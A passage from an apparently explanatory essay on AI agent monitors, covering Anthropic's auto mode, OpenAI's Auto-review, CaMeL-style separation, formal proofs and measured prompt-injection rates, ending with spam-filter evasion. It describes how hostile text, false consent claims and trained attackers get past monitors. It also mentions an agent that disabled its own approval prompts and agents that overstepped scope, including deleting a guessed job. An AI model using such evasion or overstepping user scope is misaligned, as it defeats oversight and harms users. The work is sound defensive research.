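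This test was harsher in one respect than the threat from a hostile web page, because the attacker could rewrite the session's record, whereas someone who writes a web page controls only the page's text. But the monitor was learning to detect an agent's concealment. Merkelbach and Hobbhahn's result doesn't show that it would also get better at ignoring text on a web page that is addressed directly to it or that falsely says the user has consented.

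Apollo Research's *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (2026) proposes to do this on a much larger scale, with hundreds of attacking teams of models training against hundreds of defending ones. It envisions spending $10 million to $100 million on monitors for coding agents. In early results, combining several monitors' verdicts helped, and so did further training. Monitors that investigate with tools, or debate each other before a judge, had not beaten the simple combinations.

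### Attacks that nobody has tried yet

One objection is that each round of training protects a monitor only against attacks like those it was trained on. OpenAI's results partly support this. It had been training each new model against GPT-Red's weaker predecessors, starting with GPT-5.3 according to its announcement, or GPT-5.2 according to the accompanying paper, *GPT-Red* (2026). Yet the finished GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate was also measured against the attacker that helped train it, and a stronger successor might succeed much more often. Even familiar attacks can still work after retraining. OpenAI reports that one class of attack, which worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time, works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10% of the time.

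Still, some of the protection carries over to new attacks, as shown by Apollo's unseen attacks and the six unfamiliar attackers in Merkelbach and Hobbhahn's test. How far it extends is less clear. Apollo's before-and-after comparison used attacks that nobody had tailored to the strengthened monitor, and Merkelbach and Hobbhahn's six attackers were prompted, not trained against the new monitor. A tougher test would train a new attacker against the finished monitor. The choice of attacker can greatly change the result. In *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that one monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers generated them.

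Apollo Research hopes that repeated rounds will favour the defender, because the monitor improves in each one while the AI models it watches in the real world get no such chance to adapt. This is plausible for an agent that misbehaves on its own and never trains against its monitor, but less convincing for a person who writes hostile web pages. Such a person can install the same coding agent and practise, and OpenAI has published Auto-review's code and default policy. Outsiders may learn more slowly because they lack OpenAI's computing power and its view of the agent's reasoning, but they need only one attack that works, while the developer has to find and fix many.

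Whether the developer can keep ahead of attackers therefore depends on repair time as well as miss rates. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers find a new way past a monitor every three months, and that each one works until the developer fixes the monitor. If the fix takes a week, users are exposed about 8% of the time. If it takes six weeks, they are exposed nearly half the time, even if the monitor scores 99% on every test between attacks. OpenAI says its "rapid response loop" also uses techniques seen in real attacks, but it doesn't report how long a repair takes.

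During those weeks, users depend on whatever else limits the agent. OpenAI combines Auto-review with sandboxing, agent identities, and tools for observing what agents do when it runs long-running agents internally. If a hostile page fools the reviewer, an identity with limited permissions can still keep the agent out of the payroll system.

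## The case for showing the monitor less

Retraining makes a monitor harder to fool with hostile text, but a developer can also keep the text away from it. A hidden passage on a web page can't directly influence a monitor that never receives the page, however well the attacker writes it. On this view, designers should check whether the monitor needs each text in its input to do its job.

Filters that read incoming text have a poor record against persistent attackers. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) summarises a study in which fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences and kept revising their attempts. Two of the defences, PIGuard and Model Armor, are models that screen text for attacks. Both stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the researchers' automated attacks succeeded 71% of the time against PIGuard and 90% against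 Model Armor.

### Auto mode, step by step

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code withholds most outside text from its monitor. Anthropic describes what happens when the agent proposes an action:

1. Ordinary software checks the action against an allowlist. Reading files, searching text and other operations that can't change anything go ahead at once, as do specific commands that the user has pre-approved.
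2. Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the monitor, including shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project. A quick stage produces a single token, which either allows the action or flags it.
4. If the quick stage flags the action, the model receives the same input again with a different final instruction, which asks it to reason carefully before deciding.
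5. If the monitor allows the action, it runs, and a separate probe scans the result before the agent reads it. If the monitor blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way.

The second step assumes that a project file can't do much harm by itself. This was false for an earlier version of GitHub's Copilot, in which text in a source file could lead the agent to edit a project settings file and so turn off its own approval prompts. Claude Code has a list of protected paths for this or a similar reason. Anthropic says Claude Code never automatically approves edits to those paths unless the user has enabled a mode that bypasses permissions.

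The software removes the agent's explanations, the descriptions attached to its tool calls, and all tool results before the monitor sees anything, leaving only the user's messages and the agent's bare commands. Suppose the agent reads a file containing an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address, and tries to follow it. The monitor sees the command but not the file, and can reject the command because the user never asked for it.

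Anthropic tested the monitor on actions by its own employees' agents, on real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions, and on synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, many of them disguised:

| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

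The reasoning stage removes about 95% of the false alarms, but the monitor then misses about three times as many synthetic thefts. Anthropic calls the 17% figure "the honest number".

Anthropic also tried adding the agent's messages and the tool results to what the monitor reads, which made it worse at catching overeager actions. Anthropic thinks a shorter transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less chance to sway the verdict with its own framing. Nobody was attacking the agent in those cases, so withholding text seems to help even when none of it is hostile, though Anthropic doesn't say how large the difference was. A version that read even less, only the tool calls, missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

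### Names the monitor can't trace

The main drawback Anthropic names is that the monitor can't always tell where the agent got its information. Suppose a user asks the agent to cancel a job on a shared computer, and the agent proposes to cancel "abc123". The monitor doesn't see tool results, so it can't tell whether the agent found that name by querying the computer or made it up. Anthropic's incident log includes a similar case, in which an agent picked the job whose name looked closest and tried to delete it.

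In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents routine jobs, such as cancelling tasks and deleting old files, without saying whose tasks or files the agents could touch. Claude Code's monitor, which doesn't read tool results, approved 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended scope. The monitor in OpenAI's Codex, which does read them, approved 78 of 84 such actions. Each monitor judged its own agent's actions, so these counts don't show which design is better.

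For a fairer comparison, Yang and colleagues had nine models judge the same 227 actions with and without tool results. The models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions without the results and 62% with them. The results could hardly have helped, because 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results. When the researchers added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to touch, the models missed 9% without tool results and 2% with them. For cancelling jobs by identifier, tool results cut the miss rate from 60% to 4%.

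Withholding tool results weakens a monitor only slightly when the user's instructions are vague, but more when they are precise. For example, if the agent may cancel only Alex's jobs, the monitor needs the tool results to check whether job abc123 belongs to Alex. Yang and colleagues tested no attacks on the monitors, so their results measure how much withholding weakens monitoring but not how well it protects against attacks.

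A benchmark by Pramod and colleagues suggests that a monitor can read hostile text and still do well if it is asked the right question. They tested Google's Gemma 4 as a monitor on prompt injections, allowing it to flag at most 10% of harmless transcripts. It caught 81.5% of the injections when it received only the agent's latest message, and 99.7% when it received the whole conversation and rated the agent's latest action. When it received the whole conversation but rated the intent of the tasks in it, it did little better than chance at telling harmful transcripts from harmless ones. Unlike auto mode's monitor, the version that read only the latest message didn't see the user's request, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much withholding text hurts detection. The injected text was also addressed to the agent, and text addressed to the monitor might have done more damage to the version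 that read everything.

Ordinary software can recover some of the lost facts. Since the pilot with Apollo Research, Claude Code has given its monitor information that the software looks up itself. Anthropic says, for example, that before a command that could discard unsaved work, the monitor sees which files have changed, and that it now also checks whether code is going to a public or private repository.

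That check could miss a leak to a public repository. The monitor accepts a private repository as a place for confidential material, and according to Anthropic's configuration guide, it treats a repository as private unless the name and host, or something else it can read, indicate otherwise. If the agent looks the repository up and finds that it is public, that tool result never reaches the monitor, so the user has to say in a message that the repository is public.

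Anthropic has otherwise kept to the original design. Its monitor still doesn't read command output, and since version 2.1.283 auto mode has been the starting mode for terminal sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic has also added rules that the user's consent can't override, such as one against sending secrets to outsiders. These rules should help against false claims of consent, but a language model still has to recognise when one applies.

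### A command is text too

A monitor that isn't shown the page must still read the hijacked agent's commands, which can contain file names, comments and entire scripts. Anthropic can strip the agent's explanation because the action is the same without it, but it can't strip the command.

Anthropic accepts that an injection that hijacks the agent may also get past the monitor. It argues that this is much harder than fooling either model alone, since the attacker must get past the probe and then steer the agent into a command that the monitor, which never saw the page, judges to be safe and wanted. That seems right, but the test by Trajectory Labs can't show how much harder it is, because almost none of the attacks got past Anthropic's agents even without the monitor.

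A command can also reveal too little. The monitor is instructed to judge an action by its actual effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the monitor examines the script. It can't do this for a downloaded program whose contents it never receives. Rehberger's attack on auto mode, discussed by Willison (2026), relied on such a file.

The monitor does read one file from the project, CLAUDE.md, where Claude Code's users keep standing instructions. This lets a line such as "never force push" apply to both models. The monitor ignores its own settings if they are stored in the project folder, because a stranger's project could otherwise grant itself permissions. A stranger could also write CLAUDE.md, but Anthropic seems to have judged that file too useful to withhold from the monitor.

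The probe constantly reads hostile text and may well share the weaknesses of PIGuard and Model Armor. But it can only add a warning to what the agent reads, and it can't approve anything, so a page that fools the probe leaves the agent about as exposed as it would be without one.

### A reader with no tools

In 2023, Willison proposed applying this division of labour to the agent itself. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes his dual-model pattern, in which one model plans and acts but never reads untrusted content, and a second, "quarantined" model reads that content but has no tools.

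In the example of the product review page with a hidden demand for payment, the planning model sees only the user's request. It plans to fetch the page, have the quarantined model summarise it, and save the summary. The hidden passage can ruin the summary, but it can't cause a payment because the plan doesn't include one. This remains true even if the quarantined model obeys every word on the page, so nobody needs to know the model's miss rate to rely on it.

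The pattern doesn't guarantee that the quarantined model's answers are correct. For example, if the plan is to pay whoever the invoice names, an attacker who writes the invoice decides who gets the money.

It also fails if the plan asks the quarantined model for a verdict. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) shows this using a model of a support desk, where a customer must give the right credential before the desk releases the details of an order. The plan shows a quarantined model the customer's email and the correct credential, and asks whether they match. An attacker who doesn't know the credential can write an email that makes the model answer yes, and the same email works for every customer.

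Dongol found real examples in the records of Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to guard accounts with secret access codes. One short input got past 43 of these prompts, which used 36 different codes. (Dongol selected the 43 because they failed, so they don't give a failure rate.)

The fix is to have the quarantined model only extract the credential from the email, without seeing the correct one, and have ordinary code compare the two. An attacker who controls the model's answer still has to supply the right credential. An agent monitor could check a payment the same way. A model would read the invoice and report the account number, and code would look for that number among the accounts the user has approved. This works only if someone has recorded what the user approves in a form that code can compare, and no such record exists for many of an agent's actions.

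### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", is a 2025 design by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues that adds data labels to the dual-model pattern. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the reviews and wants it emailed to a colleague, Dana:

1. The planning model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python language. The program fetches the page, asks the quarantined model for a summary, looks up Dana's address and sends the email.
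2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It labels every value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the page and returns a summary. The interpreter stores this as a labelled variable, so any instruction in it never reaches the planning model.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require that the address came from the user's contacts and that Dana may read everything that went into the summary.

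Labels of this kind provide a record of each value's origin, which auto mode's monitor lacks. If an interpreter had labelled "abc123", the label would show whether it came from a query, and an attacker couldn't change the label with persuasive text, because the interpreter doesn't derive it from the content. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the policies block unauthorised data flows even when an attacker changes a recipient's address or a file name. Labels can also catch leaks that a sandbox would allow. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that a sandbox that permits email can't stop a plausible email containing sensitive data.

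CaMeL doesn't ensure that the summary is true. A hostile page can still make the quarantined model report that a dangerous product is safe, and Dana will receive that claim in an email from someone she trusts. CaMeL's guarantee also depends on the policy and the interpreter being sound. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that features inherited from Python make programs hard to analyse before they run, which hinders strong guarantees about where information can go.

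*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injections in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with "comparable task performance". An average can hide which tasks suffer. A fixed plan like CaMeL's suits a request to summarise a page and email the result, but not a request to do whatever a client's email asks, since the steps are in the email. It also fits coding poorly, because an agent tracking down a bug usually chooses each step after reading the output of the last one.

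For agents that can't plan ahead, Meta has proposed a coarser separation, the "Agents Rule of Two". In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties: it reads untrusted content, it can reach sensitive systems or private data, and it can change things or communicate with outsiders. Willison considers this the best practical advice, though he objects that an agent that reads untrusted content and can change things can do harm even without access to sensitive systems or private data. An agent that needs all three properties should have human approval "or another reliable means of validation", so using a monitor for this still depends on whether the monitor is reliable.

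### What the proofs cover

In November 2026 Dongol published computer-checked proofs of what several of these defences guarantee for agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted. The proofs assume the worst case, in which the attacker decides which content the model obeys.

Dongol compares the real agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted content. TE(*r*) is the ordered list of trusted inputs and actions in a run *r*. If two runs of the real agent have the same trusted inputs but different lists, something else, normally the attacker's text, has changed what the agent did. The agent has "relative integrity" if, for every run *r* in such a pair, the reference agent has a run *r′* with TE(*r′*) = TE(*r*). The reference agent may read different untrusted content in *r′*.

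Relative integrity rules out harm that an attacker can cause only by getting the agent to follow instructions, but it allows harm that false information could also cause. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the agent follows an instruction in the invoice to pay Mallory instead, relative integrity still holds, because the reference agent would have made the same payment if the invoice had simply named Mallory as the payee. If the agent follows an instruction to pay Mallory as well as Bob, or to delete the email afterwards, relative integrity fails, because the reference agent pays once and deletes nothing.

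A matching property, relative security, requires that the real agent leak nothing that the reference agent wouldn't. Dongol checked small model agents against both:

| Defence | Prevents extra actions | Prevents extra leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw risky tools by the first untrusted read | Yes | Yes |
| Withdraw them after that read | No | No |
| Allow only one approved web address | No | Yes |
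| Mark untrusted text and tell the model not to obey it | No | No |
| Quarantined model, unlabelled answers | Yes | No |
| Quarantined model, labelled answers | Yes | Yes |
| User approves a tool | No | No |
| User approves the exact call | Yes, if the model doesn't obey the attacker forever | Yes, on the same condition |

The support desk passes both checks but is still insecure. It passes because the reference desk would also confirm a correct guess and send the details to an honest customer, so neither the leak nor the reply is new on its own. Dongol therefore adds a stricter property, "relative robustness", which requires the same runs of the reference agent to account for the leak and the actions together. The support desk fails this because no single honest email could unlock two customers' orders.

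Defences that let all the text through can block legitimate work or still allow some attacks. In an AgentDojo task, the agent has to pay a bill that contains a hidden demand for a second payment. Withdrawing the payment tool before the agent reads the bill stops the theft but also leaves the bill unpaid. A list of approved payees lets the legitimate payment through, but an injection could still make the agent pay a listed company twice. Labels on the quarantined model's answers can also block legitimate replies when those answers draw on private data. At the support desk, withdrawing the reply tool once the agent has read an email would prevent it from answering any customer.

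Dongol applies the same definitions to partitioned enclaves. An enclave is a protected area of a computer, such as Intel's SGX, that shields a program from the rest of the machine. Developers often move some of the program's functions outside the enclave, where a hostile machine can make them return anything. The reference in this case is the same program with every function inside the enclave. An enclave that receives answers from a hostile machine has much the same problem as a planner that receives answers from a quarantined model, though Dongol doesn't propose running agents or monitors in enclaves.

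Suppose the enclave holds a table of keys and values, and a function outside suggests where in the table to find a key. The machine can make the enclave return the wrong value if the enclave uses the suggestion unchecked. The enclave prevents this by comparing the suggested entry with the key and searching the table itself when they differ. All the partitioned programs that Dongol proved secure either check an outside value against something the attacker can't alter or don't use it. A planner can check a payee this way, but it has nothing to check a summary against.

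A value from a genuine source can still mislead if it is out of date. In one of Dongol's cases, a device issues one-time passwords and stores its counter, encrypted and authenticated, on an untrusted disk. The machine can't forge a counter, but it can restore an old one, which makes the device issue the same password twice. Dongol's fix is to keep the counter's version number in memory that the machine can't restore to an earlier state.

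## Do more capable models resist manipulation by what they read?

Keeping hostile text away from a monitor also deprives it of facts it needs, and a fixed plan rules out many tasks. Developers could avoid these drawbacks if better models stopped being swayed by what they read. Most published measurements concern agents, or models that grade text, so they are only indirect evidence about agent monitors. They suggest that newer models obey hidden commands much less often than older ones, and that bigger monitors keep better track of a long record. There is much less evidence that models have become harder to deceive with false claims.

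### Models that grade text

A language-model judge scores text or picks the better of two answers. Developers use judges for tasks such as ranking chatbots. Like monitors, judges may read text written to sway them.

*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) introduced RobustJudge, a framework for attacking judges automatically, and tested ten judges without finding a model family that was robust throughout. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the framework covers 15 attack methods and 12 models. An attack that combines several kinds of manipulation succeeded every time against Openchat-3.5, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Another, which searches for effective wording by trial and error, succeeded every time against Qwen-2.5-7B and 90% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are weak evidence of how a monitor built on a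 leading 2026 model would perform.

The survey's findings about tasks may last longer. Judges of translations were much easier to fool than judges of mathematics or logic, apparently because an attacker can exploit the surface features of a translation without making sense. By analogy, a monitor that checks whether the user asked for a payment may be harder to fool than one that rates how risky the payment looks. Rewording the judge's instructions also shifted robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so a developer might gain as much by rewriting a monitor's instructions as by replacing the model.

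*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) reported on four kinds of attack, with 200 trials per judge across four tasks. Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, was the most vulnerable to three of the four. But a model's family and safety training mattered as well as its size. A committee of judges from different families resisted the attacks better, probably because its members made different mistakes. This supports the worry that a monitor and an agent from the same family will fail together.

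### Hidden commands and newer models

Developers publish most of their figures for leading models in system cards, the reports that accompany new releases. These usually give an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent obeys a hidden command.

Attackers' success rates have fallen a long way. In late 2025, the security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with very strong attacks. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Rates for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%. By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting rates of 0.1% with one attempt and 1.0% with fifteen for Claude Fable 5.1. These results came from a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models.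 The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% with fifteen attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

Against Opus 4.5, Willison's patient attacker gains less from repeated attempts than simple arithmetic suggests. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time, but Gray Swan found a rate of 63%. Evidently, almost no attacks work in some scenarios.

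The two Gray Swan tests used different attacks, so comparing them overstates or understates progress by an unknown amount. Claude Opus 5's results show how much such differences can matter. Its attack success rate with fifteen attempts was 2.0% according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, but 4.8% in Anthropic's September report, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the test.

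Anthropic's browser tests show a similar decline. According to figures VentureBeat took from the company's May 2026 system card, attacks on models without extra safeguards succeeded 50.7% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. In September, on a different set of 110 browser environments, the rates ranged from 0.28% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 6.04% for Fable 5. When auto mode added the probe and the monitor, one attack succeeded against Fable 5 and none against the other three models. Testers had developed these attacks against the older Opus 4.7, which made them easier for newer models to resist.

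Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's latest figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, where the command arrives in outside content such as web pages. Roughly one indirect attack in 35 worked, compared with one direct attack in 10,000. A monitor that reads tool results faces the indirect kind.

Google has published less. According to VentureBeat, its Gemini 3 model card reported improvements over earlier models but no absolute success rates. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only one it knows of that has broken Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but its claim also implies that other benchmarks found none in that model.

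### A stronger attacker

Results look very different when the attacker can practise. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, trains against earlier Claude models on 40 coding scenarios, then makes 200 attempts at each scenario against the latest models. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for the existing version of Shade and for a stronger one, which had trained for longer on more varied attacks. All the models in this table used extended reasoning:

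| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |

Opus 5's failure rate rose from 2.7% to 90.9% because the attacker improved. Anthropic considers the stronger test far easier for attackers than real conditions, since the attacker, Shade, trains on the same scenarios used to score it. Real attackers rarely know the details of their target system, and each failed attempt risks detection. But they can practise on their own copy of a coding agent and easily guess popular tasks.

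Without probes, Sonnet 5 did best, although it is less capable than Opus 5. The Fable results are harder to interpret because a separate classifier passed requests it suspected of involving hacking to the older Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, this happened to about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Fable 5.1 may be very robust, or the classifier may have removed the most dangerous attacks first.

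The last column is evidence about whether two defences fail on the same attacks. Adding probes stopped about four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 5, but only about one-fifth for Sonnet 5, so the probes seem to have missed most of the attacks that could fool Sonnet 5. The probes for Sonnet 5 might also just be worse. If this pattern holds elsewhere, adding a second reader will help least against the best attacks.

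### Capability or training?

Among older models, the more capable ones were often easier to hijack. In *AgentWatcher*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on AgentDojo without any defence. One standard attack hijacked Gemini 2.0 Flash 11% of the time and the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash 46%. The rate was 22% for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-4.1-mini. Claude Haiku 3, which completed the smallest share of its ordinary tasks, was also the hardest to hijack, at 6%.

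Part of the reason may be that a hijacked agent has to be competent enough to carry out the attacker's task, and a weak agent can fail at that task for the same reasons it fails at legitimate ones. A weak monitor lacks this protection, because it can do what the attacker wants by outputting a single word that means "allow".

The later improvement therefore probably comes more from training against attacks than from general capability. For example, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, and its failure rate fell sharply. Developers don't publish enough to separate the two causes, but if capability alone were enough, Sonnet 5 would be unlikely to beat Opus 5. Anthropic found another mismatch in Claude Mythos 5, which set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark but scored between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety tests.

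Letting a model reason before it answers is another way to make it more capable, but the effect on its resistance to manipulation is mixed. Against the stronger Shade, reasoning cut Sonnet 5's failure rate from 40.3% to 19.5% but raised Opus 5's from 84.9% to 90.9%. When the agents controlled a computer through its graphical interface, reasoning cut Opus 5's rate from 3.57% to 0.18%. These results matter for monitors like Claude Code's, whose quick first stage gives a verdict without reasoning.

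### False claims

A model that has learned to ignore commands in web pages can still be misled by false claims in them. Attackers seem to be moving toward this kind of deception. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI observed in its March 2026 guidance that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster wins someone's trust with a plausible story.

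Anthropic's September report suggests that one model can be better than another at resisting commands but worse at resisting false claims. Fable 5.1 obeyed fewer hidden commands than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Opus 5. The second finding comes from a general audit of the model's behaviour, not a test of it as a monitor, and Anthropic's summary doesn't give the size of the difference.

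In the same report, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. No model since Claude Opus 4.7 had shown this bias. A developer who uses one Claude model to monitor another might therefore do well not to tell the monitor the agent's name.

Greater intelligence also can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose a web page says that the user approved a payment last week, and the monitor has no record of last week. A brilliant monitor has no more evidence than a mediocre one. Either can reject all such claims, but it will then reject the true ones too. A record of the user's approvals that the page's author can't alter would settle the matter. Similarly, the models that Yang and colleagues tested improved once the request stated what the agent could touch.

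When the monitor does have evidence against a claim, a more capable model should do better, because the monitor has to keep track of a long record to find the relevant message and notice the contradiction.

### Losing track of a long text

Wang and colleagues argue that existing injection detectors become much less effective as the text gets longer. Their own system, AgentWatcher, tries to avoid this by shortening what the monitor reads:

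1. The agent proposes an action, such as sending money.
2. A language model processes the user's task, the outside text and the action together. Its attention weights indicate how heavily it draws on each part of the outside text when processing the action.
3. AgentWatcher keeps the three stretches of text with the most weight, each about 210 tokens long.
4. A small monitor with 4 billion parameters reads those stretches, the task and the action, and applies a written list of rules about what counts as an injection.

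On AgentDojo, the older detector PIGuard cut the attack success rate from 22% to 6%. When the attacks were in long government reports that a model had to summarise, PIGuard cut the rate only from 86% to 80%. On the same reports, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a larger model from OpenAI that reasons about a written policy, cut it from 86% to 23%, and AgentWatcher cut it to 6%.

These tests differ in more than length, and another of Wang and colleagues' experiments suggests that length isn't the main problem. When they gave their monitor the full government reports without selecting passages first, attacks still succeeded only 6% of the time. Across all six long-text datasets, simple attacks succeeded on average about 6% of the time with the full text and 3% with the selected passages. So selecting passages helps, but most of the advantage over PIGuard came from the monitor itself, which Wang and colleagues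 had trained on 20,000 examples. The protection is also slow, taking about eight seconds per check, and they recommend reserving it for risky actions.

The misuse-monitoring benchmark by Pramod and colleagues gives the clearest view of what size does for a monitor. They ran four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on 1,881 transcripts in which an agent had obeyed an injection and 853 in which it had ignored one. The first two columns of results show the share of harmful transcripts each monitor caught while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. The last shows how often it scored a random harmful transcript above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing:

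| Parameters | Latest message only | Whole conversation, rating the latest action | Whole conversation, rating the intent of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 59% | 46% | 0.71 |
| 4 billion | 60% | 73% | 0.58 |
| 9 billion | 62% | 88% | 0.59 |
| 27 billion | 75% | 99.8% | 0.61 |

The smallest monitor did worse when it read the whole conversation than when it read one message. The larger monitors did better with the whole conversation, and the largest missed almost nothing. Whether a developer should show a monitor less text therefore depends partly on the monitor's size.

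Size alone doesn't determine the result here either. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 2024, caught 79%, fewer than the newer 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 each caught about 97%, though Haiku judged only a quarter of the transcripts. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard, which are sold specifically as safety filters, caught only about half and about a quarter, probably because neither had a category for an agent that obeys an injected instruction.

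More capable models still performed poorly as monitors when they rated the intent of the tasks. Every transcript contained a hostile instruction, including the harmless transcripts, in which the agent had ignored it. A monitor that reacts to hostile text therefore flags both harmful and harmless transcripts, however capable it is.

Pramod and colleagues warn that good scores on their benchmark don't show that a monitor can withstand a deliberate adversary. The hidden instructions all came from one family of attacks, and nobody adjusted them to fool the monitor. The 99.8% result is strong evidence that a large monitor can follow what happened in a long record, but not that it would ignore a passage written to fool it.

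### Messages to AI reviewers outside the laboratory

People already write text to manipulate AI readers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found seventeen scientific manuscripts containing requests for AI reviewers to give favourable reviews, hidden in white or tiny type. The authors evidently expected some referees to use a language model to review the manuscripts. Nobody knows how many reviews the hidden text changed.

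A month earlier, the security company Check Point had described malware containing text that asked AI analysts to report it as harmless. Check Point gave the sample to two of OpenAI's models, and neither complied. In 2026, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a scam website with hidden text meant to get its ads past an AI moderator.

These attempts were crude and took almost no effort, so others may copy them even if they rarely work. They were also all commands, which investigators can search for. A manuscript with an invented result, or a program with a false description of what it does, looks like ordinary content, so investigators have probably missed some attempts to make AI reviewers believe something untrue.

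This trend is a good reason for developers to build monitors on recent, well-trained models and to let the larger ones read more of the record. An agent or monitor is now unlikely to obey a generic command planted on a web page. The trend justifies much less confidence against an attacker who can practise, because Opus 5 went from resisting 97% of attempts to 9% when Gray Swan trained its attacker for longer.

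## How spam filters and virus scanners were evaded, and at what cost

Gray Swan's attacker practised in a laboratory, where nobody tried to stop it. Spammers and malware writers usually have less freedom to practise, and researchers have measured how many words, test messages or days of work they need to get past a filter. The detectors in these studies are far simpler than language models, and some of the attacks relied on that simplicity. Others exploited weaknesses that an AI monitor may share, such as letting outsiders see its verdicts and learn from them.

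### How a naive Bayes filter scores a message

Many spam filters of the early 2000s used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word occurs in messages that people have already sorted into spam and honest mail. It then gives a new message this score:

log [P(spam) / P(honest)] + Σ log [P(word | spam) / P(word | honest)]

The first term reflects how common spam is in general. The sum then adds a number for each word in the message, positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter blocks the message if the total is above a threshold. The method is called "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another, so it adds their numbers whether or not the words make sense together.

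Suppose a message scores +3 and the threshold is 0. With natural logarithms, a score of +3 means odds of about 20 to 1 that the message is spam. The spammer adds a word that is three times as common in honest mail as in spam, which subtracts log 3, or about 1.1. Three such words bring the score down to −0.3, and the filter delivers the message with its advertisement unchanged. A word equally common in both kinds of mail subtracts log 1, which is zero, so adding neutral words doesn't help. The spammer therefore has to find out which words lower the score.

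### A game between the filter and the spammer

Disguising a message also has a cost, because an advertisement buried in irrelevant words sells less. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models this as a game in which each change to a message costs the spammer something and getting a blocked message delivered brings a gain. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than the gain.

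Suppose delivery is worth 20 to the spammer and each added word reduces that by 1. The spammer still gains by adding three words to the message that scores +3. A message that scores +30 would need 28 such words, so the spammer doesn't bother, and the filter blocks it even though 28 words would have fooled it.

The filter then works out which spam messages a spammer would have changed into the one that just arrived, and includes their probabilities when estimating how likely this one is to be spam. A message that only just passes because of a few very innocent words therefore becomes suspicious.

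Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam messages and 2,412 honest ones from a linguistics mailing list:

| Spammer's changes | Spam missed by the ordinary filter | Spam missed by the adjusted filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | not reported |
| Up to 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words totalling up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Up to 20 words replaced by synonyms | 408 | 164 |

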